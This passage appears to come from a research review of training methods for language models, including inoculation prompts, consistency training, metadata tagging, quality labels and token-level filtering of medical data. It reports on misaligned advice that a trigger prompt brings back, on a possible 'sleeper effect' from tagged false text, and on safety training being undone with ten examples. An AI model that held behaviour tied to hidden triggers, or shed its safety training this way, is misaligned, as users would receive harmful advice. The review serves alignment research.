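An inoculation prompt can keep unwanted behaviour out of ordinary answers, but putting the prompt back often restores the behaviour. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried to remove this dependence. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two versions of a prompt, and the team applied it in three steps:

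1. They fine-tuned a model on harmful advice, such as reckless tips for extreme sports, with an inoculation prompt on every example.
2. They collected 200 of the model's answers without the inoculation prompt, which were nearly all harmless.
3. They put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions and trained the model, for one pass through the data, to give the harmless answers anyway.

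If $x$ is a question, $s$ the inoculation prompt and $y$ the answer the model gave without it, the last step lowers

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In consistency training, the model writes its own training answers. When the team restored the inoculation prompt, three models trained on the sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9–40.4% of the time. After consistency training, the rate was close to zero. The average was at most 2% for each kind of advice (sports, financial and medical). Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead lowered the rate only partially, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

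The models also improved on prompts they had not seen in this training. At most 4% of their answers were misaligned when they were given paraphrases of the inoculation prompt or indirect cues, such as an instruction to talk like an extreme-sports professional. The main exception was an instruction to be malicious and evil, which still produced more misalignment in the models trained on medical and financial advice.

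This method could help if the cake model answered 350°F in ordinary chats but 450°F when the prompt resembled its training documents. The developer would train it to give its ordinary-chat answer in both cases. But if the label had already failed and the model answered 450°F in ordinary chats, the same training would spread the false answer. Gautam and colleagues note earlier work in which consistency training reinforced misalignment that a model already had.

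They didn't test whether the repair survives later training. The repair used only two hundred examples, and safety training can be very easy to undo. Zheng and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 with ten examples.

One comparison model might show whether inoculation wears off, but accounts of its training differ. In a post about the work, Gautam and Shah describe taking an inoculated model and training it on the harmful advice again, with a neutral prompt that named only the subject. Across a range of test prompts, this model behaved about as badly as one that had never had an inoculation prompt. But according to the paper, the model was trained with the neutral prompt from the outset, in which case the result isn't evidence that inoculation wears off. Either way, the training repeated the harmful content, so it was a harsher test than training on unrelated chats and code.

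### Tags that a model can do without

Developers can also tag text during most of pretraining and then stop. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. The loss covered only the page's text, so the model could use the domain but did not learn to produce it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

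The final phase made a large difference. The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks, with no domain in the prompt.

| Use of domains in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 55.7 |
| On every page | 50.3 |
| On 90% of pages, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| On every page, then none for the last 10% | 56.7 |

Gao and colleagues found that domain tags still affected their model's performance after it had trained on 16 billion tokens without them. The model scored 60.9% on a commonsense test with the domain of a trivia site in the prompt, compared with 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This is some evidence that a tag's meaning can survive a period of training without the tag. However, the learning rate was falling during that period, so those tokens changed the weights less than they would have at a higher rate. The team didn't study post-training.

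The rise from 50.3 to 56.7 is a reason for concern about falsity labels. A model trained only on tagged text did poorly without tags, and a fairly short period of training on untagged text fixed this. Untagged training may therefore let a model use what it learned under a tag even when the tag is absent. This is useful when the text is good, but if the tag meant "false", the result could be a sleeper effect.

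The comparison is imperfect because a domain name isn't an instruction to reject the text. Replacing the domains with random strings gave the same average score, which suggests that the tags helped mainly by showing which pages belonged together. The unfamiliar format of an untagged prompt may also have caused part of the low score. If so, the last phase may have made little hidden knowledge accessible.

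### Tag the text or remove it?

Two recent projects support opposite treatments of unwanted text, but they have different aims. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept all their data and used tags to make models more capable. A judge model rated documents on qualities such as expertise and factual accuracy, and the team put a label from "low" to "high", or a short written critique, at the top. With labels on only part of the data, a 7.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7 on benchmarks, compared with 43.1 after ordinary training. In some tests, tagging reached the same score with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for the ratings.

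But the model benefited only when the prompt included a label. Without one, it did about as well as a model with ordinary training. A falsity label has to work even when a user asks about ovens without including a label. Cui and colleagues also kept the labels during fine-tuning, so their results don't show how long a label lasts when further training leaves it out.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to find medical tokens within documents and replaced those tokens with a placeholder. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. Replacing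 tokens also slightly reduced the model's ability in biology, which overlaps with medicine.

They also tested how well the removal held up by fine-tuning the model on medical text to restore the missing ability. To match an ordinary model, it needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a method for making an already trained model unlearn a subject. Removal can hold up better because it leaves less hidden knowledge for later training to uncover.

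Models trained with the medical tokens removed learned to refuse health questions more reliably than ordinary models did. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model only has to detect that the subject is unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliarity would help less with false claims, since a claim like "cakes bake at 450°F" consists of familiar words.

A developer can also choose a middle option between tagging and removal, which is to let the model read unwanted tokens but leave them out of the loss. In a labelled cake document, this would mean training on the warning and the correction but not on "450°F". When Rathi and Radford treated medical tokens this way, restoring the model's medical ability took about three times as many tokens as after RMU, but fewer than after full removal.

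Masking the content may also weaken the judgement attached to it. When Minder and colleagues trained small models on the reflections but not on the harmful documents around them, the models followed the written principles only about as well as models trained without any reflections.
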